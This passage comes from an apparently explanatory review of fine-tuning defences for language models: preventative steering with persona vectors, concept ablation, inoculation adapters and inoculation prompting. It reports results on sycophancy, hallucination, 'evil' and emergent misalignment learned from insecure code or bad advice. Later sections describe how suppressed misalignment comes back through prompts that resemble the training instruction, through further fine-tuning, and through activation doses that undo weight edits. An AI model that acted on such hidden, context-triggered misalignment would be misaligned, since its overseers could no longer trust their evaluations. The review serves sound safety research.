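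MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed these effects. The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Training on hallucinated answers had probably weakened refusals, so the apparent improvement may mostly reflect damage that the vector prevented.

Other refusal tests sometimes gave different results. In Qwen2.5 14B, the sycophancy vector did not change the HarmBench result but raised compliance with the unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise.

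Tang and colleagues suppressed hallucination much less than Chen and Arditi did. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and trained on true facts, which create less pressure to hallucinate than invented answers do. Either difference could explain the gap.

### The wrong vector and the wrong sign

A vector can describe a trait well and still fail to stop a model from learning it. In Grant and colleagues' tests, steering with the hallucination vector lowered the trait score only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 in Qwen3 4B. In Qwen3 4B, training without steering pushed slightly away from the vector, so there was no push towards the trait to reverse. But steering almost completely prevented the same model from learning to talk like a pirate, lowering that score from 95.2 to 2.5.

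Measuring the push before training can therefore reveal some bad choices with little compute. It also predicted an asymmetry between traits. With the "evil" vector added, training pushed strongly away from both sycophancy and "evil", but with the sycophancy vector added, training still pushed towards "evil". In the trained models, a strong "evil" vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while an equally strong sycophancy vector reduced "evil" only from 91.7 to 81.4. The check can miss bad choices. For example, the hallucination vector in Qwen2.5 7B passed it but gave little protection.

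Applying the right vector with the wrong sign during fine-tuning can be worse than not intervening. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs, while random vectors of the same length gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%. This matches the last row of the toy table, where the model learns more of the trait to compensate for what the intervention removes.

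Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. Their experiment supports this only for a fixed subtraction, which a model can cancel by producing more of the direction. Ablation can't be canceled that way, and Nadaf's ablation worked on openly bad advice, although it used LoRA and a larger model.

### Both methods on the same data

In the insecure-code experiment, the skill to be kept is a narrow version of the trait to be removed, so a method that stops a model from generalising anything would do well on this test. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training on data that show two unrelated habits, both of which the model would normally carry over to new prompts. In one of its nine experiments, the training answers were in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. The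 model was supposed to keep answering in French without becoming misaligned.

On average, preventative steering was better than concept ablation fine-tuning at suppressing the unwanted habit while keeping the wanted one. The confidence intervals were wide and the results varied a lot between experiments, so the average is weak evidence about which method is better for any particular task.

In their own method, Riché and colleagues replace the persona vector with a LoRA adapter trained on the unwanted habit alone. They freeze this adapter, attach it while a second adapter learns the task, and discard it after training. Like the persona vector, the frozen adapter supplies the habit during training, but it can represent habits that no single direction captures. It suppressed the unwanted habit more than preventative steering did but preserved less of the wanted one. A variant that learns when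 to apply the frozen adapter preserved about as much of the wanted habit as preventative steering and still suppressed more of the unwanted one. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect.

An instruction can serve the same purpose. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to show the trait during training, for example by calling the model a malicious assistant, and drops the instruction afterwards. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, an instruction that presented the code as a legitimate security exercise cut misalignment from 4.75% to zero.

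### Whether the trait comes back

Prompts can bring back a trait that inoculation prompting seemed to have removed. Riché and colleagues found that models trained this way could become misaligned again when a later prompt resembled the training instruction, even if that prompt told them not to be malicious. Their basic adapter left no such triggers in the three experiments that checked for them most closely, perhaps because it is removed before anyone uses the model.

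Preventative steering may also leave some of the trait tied to its training context. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, most of the remaining "evil" behaviour disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) differed from the one used in training. A test with a new system prompt could therefore make the protection look more complete than it is.

Editing the weights of a finished model worked even less well. Nadaf removed the trait's directions from the weights that write to the residual stream, then added the trait back to the activations in increasing doses. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. A newly computed trait direction lay about 97% within the subspace Nadaf had removed.

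Further training can also bring a trait back. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines five models with steering built into their weights. Ordinary fine-tuning left those weight changes in place, but the steered behaviour sometimes reverted anyway, especially when the new training worked against it. Inspecting only the weights would not have revealed the reversion.

The toy example suggests that preventative steering has a similar limit. Further training on the same data without the vector would push a from 0 towards 3 again, so the vector has to be present whenever the data contain the trait. Tests of whether a trait returns need careful controls. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and the apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.
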